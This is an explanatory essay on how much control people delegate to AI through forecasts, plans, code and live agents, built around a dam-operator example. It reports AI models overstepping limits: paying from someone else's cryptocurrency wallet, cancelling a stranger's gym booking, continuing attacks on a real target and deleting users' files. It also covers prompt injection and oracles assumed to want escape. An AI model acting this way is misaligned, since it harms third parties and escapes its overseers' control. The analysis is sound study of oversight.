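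Before the work was done, reviewers often assumed that a method would succeed. Afterwards they could see whether it had, and they also noticed problems that had been there all along, such as missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements. On most measures, the scores before and after were only weakly related. The AI plans that had most excited readers tended to excite reviewers somewhat less once the work was done.

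Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones may write plans that hold up better. The study's finding about readers is harder to dismiss, because they were experts judging plans in their own field, with no reason to hurry. The study also shows that the amount of control delegated depends on which outcome one measures. Each plan largely determined what a researcher worked on for about a hundred hours, because nobody was allowed to change the method. But the average quality of the finished work showed no clear difference between plans written by an AI and plans written by a person.

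A failed project in this field wastes some time and money, so trying a plan out is a reasonable way to check it. The operator can't create a flood to try out the AI's schedule. She could run it through a river model using records of the last big storm, which would test whether the method works in a similar storm. That test wouldn't show whether the crew can reach the gate at night when the road is under water.

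## Executable code: answers that act when run

A dam operator who decides every night whether to open the gate could ask the AI for a program that does it for her. The program might read the water level every minute, open the gate when the level rises above four metres and shut it when the level falls below three. Once it is running, the flood risk depends on the AI's answer even while she is asleep, because the program moves the gate without anyone having to act.

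A person who carries out a plan also checks its steps. An operator whose plan says to open the gate at nine would wait if she saw campers on the riverbank. The program would open it anyway, unless it included a check for campers. A person can also adjust the details of a plan while working, which a computer does not do when it runs a program. The researchers who tried out project plans for Si and colleagues changed about three details of each plan as they worked.

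A program also has to respond to conditions that nobody has seen yet. A three-night plan lists three gate positions, while the program has a response to every reading the sensor could send, so it settles far more choices. If the sensor's cable breaks in a storm and the program receives a reading of zero, it will treat the reservoir as empty and keep the gate shut while the water rises. Nobody chose this response, because the program's author never considered a reading of zero.

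Finally, a program can affect anything its permissions allow. The operator might want it only to move the gate, but if it runs with her access to the control system, a mistake could also switch off the flood alarm or overwrite the dam's records. The software developer Simon Willison gives similar examples for AI agents that run code, such as deleting the wrong files or clearing a database that a live service depends on. Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. The operator can limit both dangers by letting the program only read one sensor and move one gate, so that even a badly written program can't affect the alarm.

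### What she can check before running it

Code has an advantage over spoken advice because the operator can examine the whole answer before it has any effect. An engineer could read the gate program in a few minutes and check what it does if the sensor fails. The operator could also run it on records of the dam's last 200 storms to see when it would have opened the gate.

Tests cover only the conditions someone includes. If a fault in the program shows up in one storm out of 500, replaying 200 storms has only a 33% chance of revealing it. If the AI writes the tests as well as the program, it may overlook the same possibility in both.

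She can also run the program in isolation, connected to a simulated gate. This protects the valley during the test, but the results depend on how closely the simulation matches the real gate. If the simulated gate opens at once and the real one takes twenty minutes, a program that passes may still open the real gate too late.

A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input, including those nobody has seen. A specification is a precise statement of what the program must do. The operator's specification might require the program to order the gate to open whenever the reported level is above four metres. A computer could probably check the proof for a program this short.

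The proof would not help with the broken cable. A reading of zero is not above four metres, so the program meets the specification while the reservoir overflows. A program that keeps the gate open all year would also meet it but waste all the stored water. The operator could rule that out by adding that the program must never order the gate to open below three metres. But the specification would still not cover levels between three and four metres, so programs with valid proofs could behave differently there. One might leave the gate where it was, another might open it at 3.1 metres, and a third might open and shut it every minute until the motor burned out.

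A specification therefore limits delegated control to whatever it leaves open. If it fixed the gate's position for every reading, the AI would have no choice about the gate, but the operator would have to make all those choices herself. If she asked the AI to write the specification too, she would delegate most of those choices again, though she would still gain something if the specification were shorter and easier to read than the program. Mathematicians had agreed on a statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, but the people who live near a dam may never agree on what its gate program should do.

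### Who writes the code and who decides what it does

AI writes most of the new code at some technology companies. At Google, AI's share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and then to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers review this code.

The share at Anthropic is higher. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its public stock offering. The Decoder had earlier reported two figures from Anthropic, over 80% for production code and over 90% when scripts and experimental code were included. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how much the company entrusts to Claude, because a fault in experimental code usually does less harm than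 one in software that customers rely on.

Neither share measures who decided what the code should do. A separate estimate, from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, comes closer. It found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, keeps "leads" in quotation marks. Some caution is reasonable because the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may misjudge who led a project.

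The 26% is a share of research and development work, which includes choosing experiments and interpreting results, while the 90% is a share of code contributions, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much code Claude wrote under human direction. Together, the figures suggest that an AI can write nearly all of a company's code while people still lead most of its research. But the share that Claude led grew so fast in six months that people may not lead most of the research for long.

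In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. AI therefore completed roughly 12% of changes without such help. By this description, the 88% includes both changes that needed one hint and changes that a person half wrote, so it measures how often people took part but not how much they decided.

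Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, which can edit files and run programs on a user's computer. The sessions came from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. People made most of the planning decisions, and Claude made most of the execution decisions.

Some decisions about execution matter a great deal. Suppose the operator asks for a program that opens the gate when the water is dangerously high, and the AI chooses four metres as the threshold. The operator made the plan and the AI chose only one number, but a threshold of five metres might have flooded the valley. Judging how control is divided therefore requires considering what depends on each decision, as well as how many decisions each party makes.

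People may not keep most of the planning either. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The researcher's own choices may have been unusually poor at these points, so the result doesn't show that Claude would do better at routine ones.

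### How closely people check

Being able to read code is little protection if there is too much of it to read. In the third quarter of 2026, each Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news report on the share filing. If an engineer who used to contribute 100 lines a day now contributes 4,500, reading them all at ten seconds a line would take twelve and a half hours.

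Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the best evidence so far on how people supervise a coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. Users can instead turn on automatic approval for all actions and interrupt when they see a problem. On Sheridan and his colleagues' scale, this moves the agent from level 5, where the machine acts if a person approves, to level 6, where it acts unless a person objects.

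Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, and half of all turns are shorter than about 45 seconds.

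Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step but watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support this. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. The figures may also exaggerate how much individuals change, because people who distrusted the agent from the start may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

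Interrupting is a weaker check than approving when an action is quick and permanent. A user watching a program can stop it partway through a long task, but she can't react fast enough to stop it from deleting a file. Few actions seem to be permanent. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, and judged 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

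Some human involvement was visible for 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give the agent more freedom. Claude classified each action separately, without access to any review a company's staff might have done later, so the true level of checking could be higher.

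Approval rates are also hard to interpret. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests. Suppose one of 100 requests is harmful. A careful user might refuse that one and six harmless ones, while a careless user might approve it and refuse seven harmless ones. Both would approve 93%. A useful measure of control would be how often people approve requests they should refuse.

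Claude Code also has an "auto mode", in which software decides whether an action can go ahead without asking the user. Willison thinks this is better than constant requests for confirmation, because people get tired of them and click "OK". But he notes that auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases.

Claude can also return some control to the user by stopping to ask, although it decides which choices to mention. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches.

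### An assistant that stops where there is a choice

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tried to train an assistant to leave the important choices to the programmer. The assistant suggests the next piece of code as the programmer types. The researchers wanted it to write the predictable parts and then stop, so that the programmer's next action would have as much effect as possible on the finished program. They call this effect empowerment.

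The training starts with a finished program, cut off at a random point. A language model estimates how likely each following token is, a token being a word or part of one, given the code so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole continuation. The method keeps the longest continuation for which

P(next i tokens | code so far) > 2^(−η),

where i is the number of tokens and η is a threshold that the researchers choose. The assistant then learns to suggest exactly that much code. In the gate program, for example, the model might be nearly certain that a line will begin by comparing the water level with a number, but give "four metres" only a small chance because other dams use other thresholds. The assistant would write the comparison and leave the number to the operator.

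This requires no ratings from people and no guess about what the programmer wants. The model that estimates the probabilities receives only the code so far, not the problem the code is supposed to solve. The training data came from 4,138 programming problems on the competition site Codeforces. An AI model, Gemma 3, wrote the solutions as a stand-in for human programmers, and the researchers did not remove the wrong ones.

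The choice of η strongly affects how readily the assistant guesses. In the main simulations η was 0.32, so the assistant learned from continuations with a probability above about 80%. In the study with people it was 4, which lowered the limit to about 6%. If every token were 90% likely, the first setting would allow continuations of up to two tokens, and the second up to 26.

Eighteen people each worked on one of two Python programming problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. Both assistants were versions of the small language model Llama 3.1 8B. One had the new training, and the other did not and could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time.

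| | With the new training | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance. The differences in acceptance and deletion were statistically significant.

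These figures suggest that the trained assistant wrote less of the program. Participants accepted about 17 of its suggestions each, compared with about 21 from the other assistant. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, each participant accepted roughly 730 characters from the trained assistant and 1,690 from the other. On the same assumption, people deleted about 22% of what they accepted from the trained assistant and 16% from the other, so they may have deleted fewer of its characters simply because its suggestions were shorter.

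The simulations tested whether the help led to correct programs. Gemma 3 simulated the programmer on 554 competition problems, accepting or rejecting suggestions and adding up to ten tokens of its own each time. With the new assistants, its success rate was on average 192% higher than with assistants trained on the same programs without the stopping rule. Ellis and colleagues tested only competition problems, and they note that real-world code often differs in style and difficulty.

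The method depends on predictable code being safe to leave to the assistant, which is often but not always true. A variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does. But if many programs treat a missing sensor reading as zero, the assistant might add code that does the same without stopping, and the gate would stay shut while the reservoir filled.

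## Interactive policies: letting the AI respond as events unfold

A plan is a list of actions fixed in advance. A dam operator who follows one does the same thing with the gate on the third night whether the reservoir is full or nearly empty. A policy is a rule that gives an action for everything she may observe along the way. Under one policy, for example, she opens the gate tonight and opens it again tomorrow only if the gauge reads high.

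A policy settles more choices than a plan. Suppose she chooses between two gate settings on each of three nights, and the gauge reads either high or low after each of the first two. A schedule settles three choices, so there are eight possible schedules. A policy needs one choice for the first night, one for each of the two possible readings before the second, and one for each of the four possible pairs of readings before the third. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices and 2⁷ = 128 possible policies, although she will carry out only three of the seven choices. If she set the gate every hour for three days, with a high or low reading each time, a schedule would settle 72 choices and a policy about 4.7 × 10²¹.

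More choices don't always mean more control over the flood. Suppose her only remaining decision is about tomorrow night, and high and low readings are equally likely. If the gauge reads high, the flood risk is 6% with the gate open and 40% with it shut. If it reads low, releasing water is unnecessary and would add to the peak of a tributary below the dam, so the risk is 12% with the gate open and 2% with it shut.

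| Rule for tomorrow night | Average flood risk |
|---|---|
| Open whatever the reading | 9% |
| Shut whatever the reading | 21% |
| Open if high, shut if low | 4% |
| Shut if high, open if low | 26% |

A plan has to be one of the first two rules, so the AI's choice of plan can change the risk by 12 percentage points. A policy can be any of the four, which raises the difference to 22 points, because the best policy leaves the valley safer than any plan would and the worst leaves it at greater risk. But if opening the gate were safer at both readings, neither the best nor the worst policy would depend on the gauge, and the difference would be the same for plans and policies.

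### Rules on paper and rules in a model

The operator could write all seven choices on a card, read it before the storm, ask an engineer about any entry and cross one out. A program that controls the gate is also a written policy, though a longer one. If she lets an AI run the gate live, the AI picks a position each night after seeing the gauge, and the rule it follows isn't written down. She could ask beforehand what it would do in each of the seven situations, but it might act differently when one arises.

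An AI may not even follow rules that it wrote itself. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, opened a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna. In August Luna fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written, and somebody had to remind it before the firing. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing Andon Labs, so the shop may not be typical of how a business would use an AI manager.

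People often rely on live policies because they can't write the rule down. If a chess opponent has about 30 legal replies at every turn, a written policy for a player's first ten moves needs about 20 trillion entries. In the comments below *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, one reader argued that an oracle faces the same difficulty with any task in a large and chaotic world. If asked for a complete plan, the oracle may find none, run out of memory and time, or propose a plan that includes running another AI in real time. Or it may ask the user to report each new observation, and answer each report with a single action that the user probably won't understand. The reader thought that calling the system an oracle in this last case only makes people less worried than they should be.

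Others wondered how useful a short written rule could be. One thought that a list of principles, such as capturing towards the centre of the board, might contain much of what a strong player knows. Another was confident that Magnus Carlsen, the world's best player, would still easily beat a beginner who had a chess book written by God, because the beginner would have to apply its principles during the game. A written policy short enough to read usually leaves some judgement to whoever follows it.

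### When repeated advice becomes a policy

The operator can end up with a live policy without asking for one. Suppose every evening she sends the AI the latest gauge reading, asks whether to open the gate, and follows the answer. She asks only for a recommendation each time, but the answer can depend on the readings so far, so over three nights she follows one of the 128 policies without having seen it. Afterwards she knows three of its seven choices. If the gauge read high both times, she still doesn't know what the AI would have advised after a low reading.

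In a public match in March 2016, AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer, sat opposite Lee, read each of the program's moves from a screen and placed the stone on the board. AlphaGo was an oracle by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, because it affected the game only by answering the question of where to play next. But Huang's job was to play every move it chose, so the result depended on AlphaGo's answers as much as if a robot arm had placed the stones.

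The match shows that an oracle can leave people without control even when a person carries out every action. To have any control over the game, Huang would have needed his own judgement of the moves, a real option to refuse them, and enough time to use both. He was a strong amateur, but in the second game AlphaGo made a move that even professional commentators at first took for a mistake. He couldn't have played his own move instead without spoiling the match. Once a player had used two hours, the clock allowed only a minute for each move.

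A dam operator needs all three as well. If each is present on four nights out of five, independently of the others, she has all three on only about half the nights. Using her own judgement also carries a risk. Someone who vetoed every AlphaGo move that looked wrong would probably have made it play worse, and an operator who overrules a better forecaster may flood the valley.

People kept control of some things in the match. DeepMind had set AlphaGo's aim, which was to win, and its moves could affect little beyond the game. Setting an AI's aim and limiting its effects are both harder outside a board game.

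### A shop run by Claude

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an experiment with Andon Labs in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop had a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, most of whom were Anthropic employees. It could change the checkout prices itself. For physical work it emailed Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and also played the wholesaler. People had set Claude's aim, which was to make a profit without going bankrupt.

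Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It told some customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius bought many and priced them below cost, which caused the shop's steepest loss. For two days it also claimed to be a person, and it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products.

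Many of the losses came from customers who talked Claudius into discounts and free goods. Anthropic had given Claudius control over prices, but some of that control passed to anyone who could write it a persuasive message. A printed price list would not have had this problem. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. As with Luna, a stated rule was a poor guide to what the AI would do.

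The second phase went better, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock. Anthropic also added a small written policy to the live one, requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time of each new request before quoting either. Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes, though it changed too much at once to measure how much each change contributed.

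Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash, which had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. Seymour approved about 89% of requests to treat customers leniently, close to the 93% cited for people supervising coding agents. A second AI adds little independent judgement if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, and Anthropic's explanation is that Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared its blind spots.

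People were more useful as a check. Anthropic didn't let Claudius make payments, so Claudius had to consult a person before every purchase. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Claudius and Seymour were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. That employee had three things Huang had lacked: knowledge the AI hadn't used, the standing to object, and time before the deal went through. But this check seems to have depended on the right person noticing the conversation.

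Newer models are better at the business side. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending machine business for a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500, and Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,200. The score is the final bank balance, so it doesn't directly measure whether a model stays within its instructions.

### Actions nobody asked for

An instruction usually specifies a result and leaves most of the methods open. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a June 2026 test in which one of OpenAI's models needed to make a payment to finish its task. The testers hadn't given it a wallet for this, but it found one containing somebody's cryptocurrency and paid from that. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then concluded that the money was effectively abandoned because the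 wallet's details were public. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

A payment program written in advance would have specified which wallet to use. The live agent had to choose what to do when it had no wallet, and the testers probably didn't know they were delegating that choice. The case is one of 19 that OpenAI had published by mid-October. Since the company lists only misbehaviour, the list doesn't indicate how common such behaviour is.

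A similar thing happened to an ordinary user in Australia, according to Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*. He was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked an agent running on Claude whether it could move him up. The agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue, which moved the user up to third. He immediately told the agent to reverse the cancellation, but it couldn't. His question could pass for a lookup because he asked whether something was possible, but the agent was able to act and treated it as a request to do so. The wording of a query therefore doesn't determine how much control it delegates.

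Different models may also follow different policies under the same kind of instructions. Lu and Bengio describe security tests in which Anthropic's models attacked real organisations because a configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet. An older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped when it reached the same conclusion. An operator who upgrades her AI may therefore get a new policy for the gate without changing her request.

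Her wording can also have effects she doesn't expect. After two developers complained that GPT-5.6 had permanently deleted their files, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's documentation says the model may take destructive actions instead of asking the user. OpenAI considers this extremely rare, but says that instructions to be especially persistent make it worse. If the operator tells an AI to keep the valley dry whatever it takes, she may change what it does in situations she has never thought about.

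### An agent built around a predictor

Some researchers hope to avoid these problems by building the agent around a system that only predicts. Bengio and colleagues designed their Predictor to have no goals of its own, and in training it gets no feedback from the consequences of its answers. But their safety argument explicitly excludes agents built around the Predictor.

Building one takes very little. A short program could run the dam's gate as follows:

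1. Read the gauge.
2. Ask the Predictor for the flood risk with the gate open and with it shut.
3. Move the gate to the position with the lower forecast.
4. Wait until the next night and start again.

The program and the Predictor together form an interactive policy, which is at the top of the ranking, even though the program requests only six counterfactual forecasts over the whole storm and such forecasts are usually ranked well below plans and code. The operator would weigh the stored water against the flood and doubt a number that looks odd, but the program does neither.

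Bengio and colleagues accept that such a system is an agent, but they want its goals to be in code that people can read and audit, instead of hidden in a trained model. In Lu and Bengio's more detailed description, the surrounding code, or scaffold, receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. The Predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms of each action, and explicit safety criteria determine whether the action goes ahead, needs a person's approval or is replaced with a safer one.

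This is an advantage over a model that runs the gate live. Anyone who reads the third step can see that the program ignores the value of the stored water, and can correct it before the storm. But readers can't tell from the code where the gate will be on a given night, because that depends on forecasts the Predictor hasn't made yet. With only 128 policies, the operator could ask for the flood risk under each one and write the best on a card, but hourly decisions allow far too many policies to compare.

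A program that searches for the best forecast also makes the Predictor's accidental errors more dangerous. Suppose the program compares one safe schedule with 1,000 that would flood the valley, and the Predictor has a one in 200 chance of wrongly rating each bad schedule as safer than the good one. If the errors are independent, about five bad schedules will look better than the safe one. The chance that at least one does, and that the program therefore chooses a schedule that floods the valley, is over 99%, even though the Predictor rates about 99.5% of the bad schedules correctly.

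The Guardrail, the safety filter in Bengio and colleagues' design, suits a system that answers questions better than it suits an agent. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much compared with silence, on the assumption that silence is the cautious choice. But if the gate program gets no forecast, the gate stays where it is, and leaving it shut can mean a 30% chance of a flood. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an agent needs a conservative default action for such cases, and someone has to choose that action.

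The Guardrail also checks answers one at a time, while the effects of an agent's actions build up. Suppose it allows any answer that raises the odds of a disaster by less than 10%. If the probability of disaster starts at one in a thousand and 72 hourly answers each raise the odds by almost 10%, the probability ends up near 49%, even though the Guardrail approved every answer. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the safety of the whole sequence as a separate condition that developers must check or assume. They mention dividing a fixed total amount of allowed risk among the answers, but developers would first have to work out how the risks from separate answers combine.

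## Measuring delegation by causal influence

A dam operator choosing between a forecast, a three-night plan and an AI that runs the gate might want to measure how much control each one hands over. The easiest measure to calculate is the length of the answer in bits. A yes or no is one bit, a gate schedule for three nights is three bits, and a 1,000-character program is 8,000 bits at eight bits per character.

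The length of an answer limits its influence. An answer of n bits can take at most 2ⁿ forms, so the operator can respond to it in at most 2ⁿ ways. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* proves a related limit for any controller, such as a thermostat, that observes a system and reacts to it. Each bit the controller gathers by observing lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty about the system's state than it could without observing. So if the AI's answer is all the operator knows about the reservoir, a one-bit answer can improve her control over it by at most one bit.

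Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a safety design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of short permitted answers, in the extreme case yes and no. They assume, as a worst case, that the oracle wants to escape and that some message would lead its users to release it. Users who can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message can permit only shorter answers.

The limit has to cover everything the users read before they can check any of it. Suppose they trust messages of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each half might be harmless alone, but together the oracles could send any of 1,024 messages, and one of those might be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if the users can check the first half, and reward and shut down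 the first oracle, before they start the second.

Length is a poor way to rank queries, though. A probability given to two decimals can take 101 values, from 0.00 to 1.00, so it carries up to 6.7 bits, more than twice as many as the three-night schedule. But if the operator has already decided to open the gate, the forecast has no effect. If she opens it whenever the forecast is at least 20%, only whether the forecast reaches 20% affects her decision. That is at most one bit of information, but it can determine whether the flood risk is 5% or 30%.

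### Entropy and the human share

Counting only the bits that reach the gate requires a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. If Z is what the operator does, its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over her possible actions and p(z) is the probability of each. If she opens the gate on half of all nights, and nobody can tell which, the entropy is one bit. If she opens it on 90% of nights, it is 0.47 bits, because a guess of "open" will usually be right. If she opens it every night, it is zero. The conditional entropy H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about her action that remains, on average, for somebody who already knows Y, the AI's advice.

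Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, used these two quantities to divide responsibility between a person and a machine. The human share is

H(Z|Y)/H(Z),

where Y is what the machine says and Z is the action taken. If the machine's output completely determines the action, the share is 0. If knowing the output doesn't help to predict the action, the share is 1. In the full version of the model, Y also includes what the machine measured and inferred before it gave its advice. Douer and Meyer are concerned with causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual contribution to what happens, which may differ from the person's official duties or legal liability.

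The main example is a weapon system that classifies each object it detects as a target or not, while a person makes the final decision. The person and the machine observe different features, such as the object's appearance and its electromagnetic signature, and either can be wrong. The model rates each by the difference between their average readings for targets and non-targets, measured in standard deviations. It assumes that the person is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is, and weights its classification accordingly.

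When the machine discriminates more than twice as well as the person, the human share falls below 20%, and when it discriminates more than three times as well, the share is close to zero. When the two are equally good, the human share is 40% to 60% if both are accurate and 60% to 80% if both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to what the person already knows.

These figures assume that the person and the machine's designers agree about how bad each kind of mistake is. If they disagree strongly, a rational person relies less on the machine. In one modelled case, the machine discriminates three times as well as the person. The human share is below 10% when their priorities match, but rises to 40–50% when their thresholds for calling something a target differ by more than a factor of ten.

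The model gives the same human share whether the weapon needs a person's approval or fires unless a person vetoes it. Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between these arrangements is not always as large as people think. But the result follows from their assumption that the operator considers every case and makes a choice. They leave out time pressure, so the model excludes cases where the operator is too busy to respond, which are the cases where approval and veto lead to different outcomes.

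### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model on 60 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared on a screen as a rectangle. Defective items, 40% of the total, were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed an automated system's verdict on the item. Participants gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

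The researchers changed the overlap to make the task easier for half of the participants, who could judge about 87% of items correctly without help, compared with about 69% for the others. Each participant made 100 decisions with a system that was right 87% of the time and 100 with one that was right 69% of the time. Afterwards they rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Participant's accuracy | System's accuracy | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Felt contribution |
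|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model failed badly in one case. It predicted a human share of 12% when the weaker participants used the better system, but they kept 46%. They overestimated their own ability, and the larger human share made their decisions worse. They would have scored better by ignoring the rectangles and following the system.

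A second experiment gave 30 other students the harder task and two systems that were equally good at distinguishing good items from defective ones. One weighted mistakes as the participants did. The other put so much weight on catching defects that it also flagged 65% of the good items. The model predicted a human share of 12% with the first system and 73% with the second, and the measured shares were 43% and 85%.

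Across the six conditions in both experiments, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98, and between measured and felt shares it was 0.94. With only six averages, these figures show that the model ranks situations in about the right order, but its predictions of the size of a share can still be far off. In both experiments, the predictions were least accurate when a weak human worked with a strong machine that shared their priorities, which is probably the case most relevant to advanced AI. Participants' sense of their own contribution depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed.

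Managers may judge responsibility quite differently. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli dairy, where an alert signals to the control-room operator that a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. The alert is right 99.975% of the time. Cleaning a tank that still contains milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, while going to check an empty one costs 750 in lost production. Even when the operator suspects that the tank is full, the alert is right about 99.8% of the time, so the expected cost is about 11 shekels for obeying it and 748 for going to check.

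The cheapest policy is therefore always to obey, which makes the operator's computed share zero. The researchers then described to five employees a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. Only the control-room operator thought the person in the story bore little responsibility. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal. The zero also applies only to an operator who follows the cheapest policy, and nobody measured what the dairy's operators actually do.

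The human share is an average over many decisions, so nobody can calculate it for a single ruined tank or a single flood. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, proposed two other measures for such cases. One compares what the person should have believed after combining all the information with what the machine's information alone would have suggested. The closer these are, the smaller the person's share. The other rates how reasonable the action was, as

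e^U(chosen) / e^U(best),

where U is an action's expected value given what the person knew. Suppose the dam operator opens the gate at an expected loss of 35 units when keeping it shut would have cost 30. Her score is e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. If an investigator counts the same losses in units ten times as large, her score is e⁻⁰·⁵, or about 0.61. Somebody therefore has to fix the scale before the score means anything.

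### When the advice never changes

Suppose the AI advises the operator to open the gate on half of all nights and to keep it closed on the other half, and she follows either recommendation 90% of the time. She then opens the gate on half of all nights, so H(Z) is one bit. Someone who knows the advice still can't tell whether she will follow it that night, so H(Z|Y) is 0.47 bits and the human share is 0.47.

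In the rainy season, the AI advises her to open the gate every night, and she still follows the advice 90% of the time. Because the advice is always the same, knowing it no longer helps predict her actions. H(Z) and H(Z|Y) are both 0.47 bits, so the formula gives her a share of 1, as if the AI had no influence.

This is wrong. If the AI had advised her to keep the gate shut, she would have done so nine times out of ten, and the flood risk would have been 27.5% instead of 7.5%. The AI can change the risk by 20 percentage points regardless of how often it gives each kind of advice, but the formula's result depends on that frequency.

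| How often the AI advises "open" | Human share | How far the advice can change the flood risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of nights | 0.47 | 20 points |
| 90% of nights | 0.69 | 20 points |
| 99% of nights | 0.95 | 20 points |
| Every night | 1.00 | 20 points |

If she followed the same advice every night, the formula would give zero divided by zero. It also attributes every departure from the advice to her, even when she presses the wrong button by mistake.

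### Agreement without influence

The formula can also overstate a machine's influence. Suppose the operator ignores the AI, reads the water gauge herself and opens the gate whenever the level is above four metres. The AI reads the same gauge and advises opening the gate above the same level. Her actions match its advice every night, so H(Z|Y) and her share are both zero, even though she would have done the same after the opposite advice.

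A milder version of this problem affects the experiments with rectangles. Suppose a participant ignores the system, and the two each judge 87% of items correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will still agree on most items because both are usually right, so the formula gives the participant a share of 78% instead of 100%. The accurate participants had a measured share of 60% with the accurate system, so their true share was probably higher.

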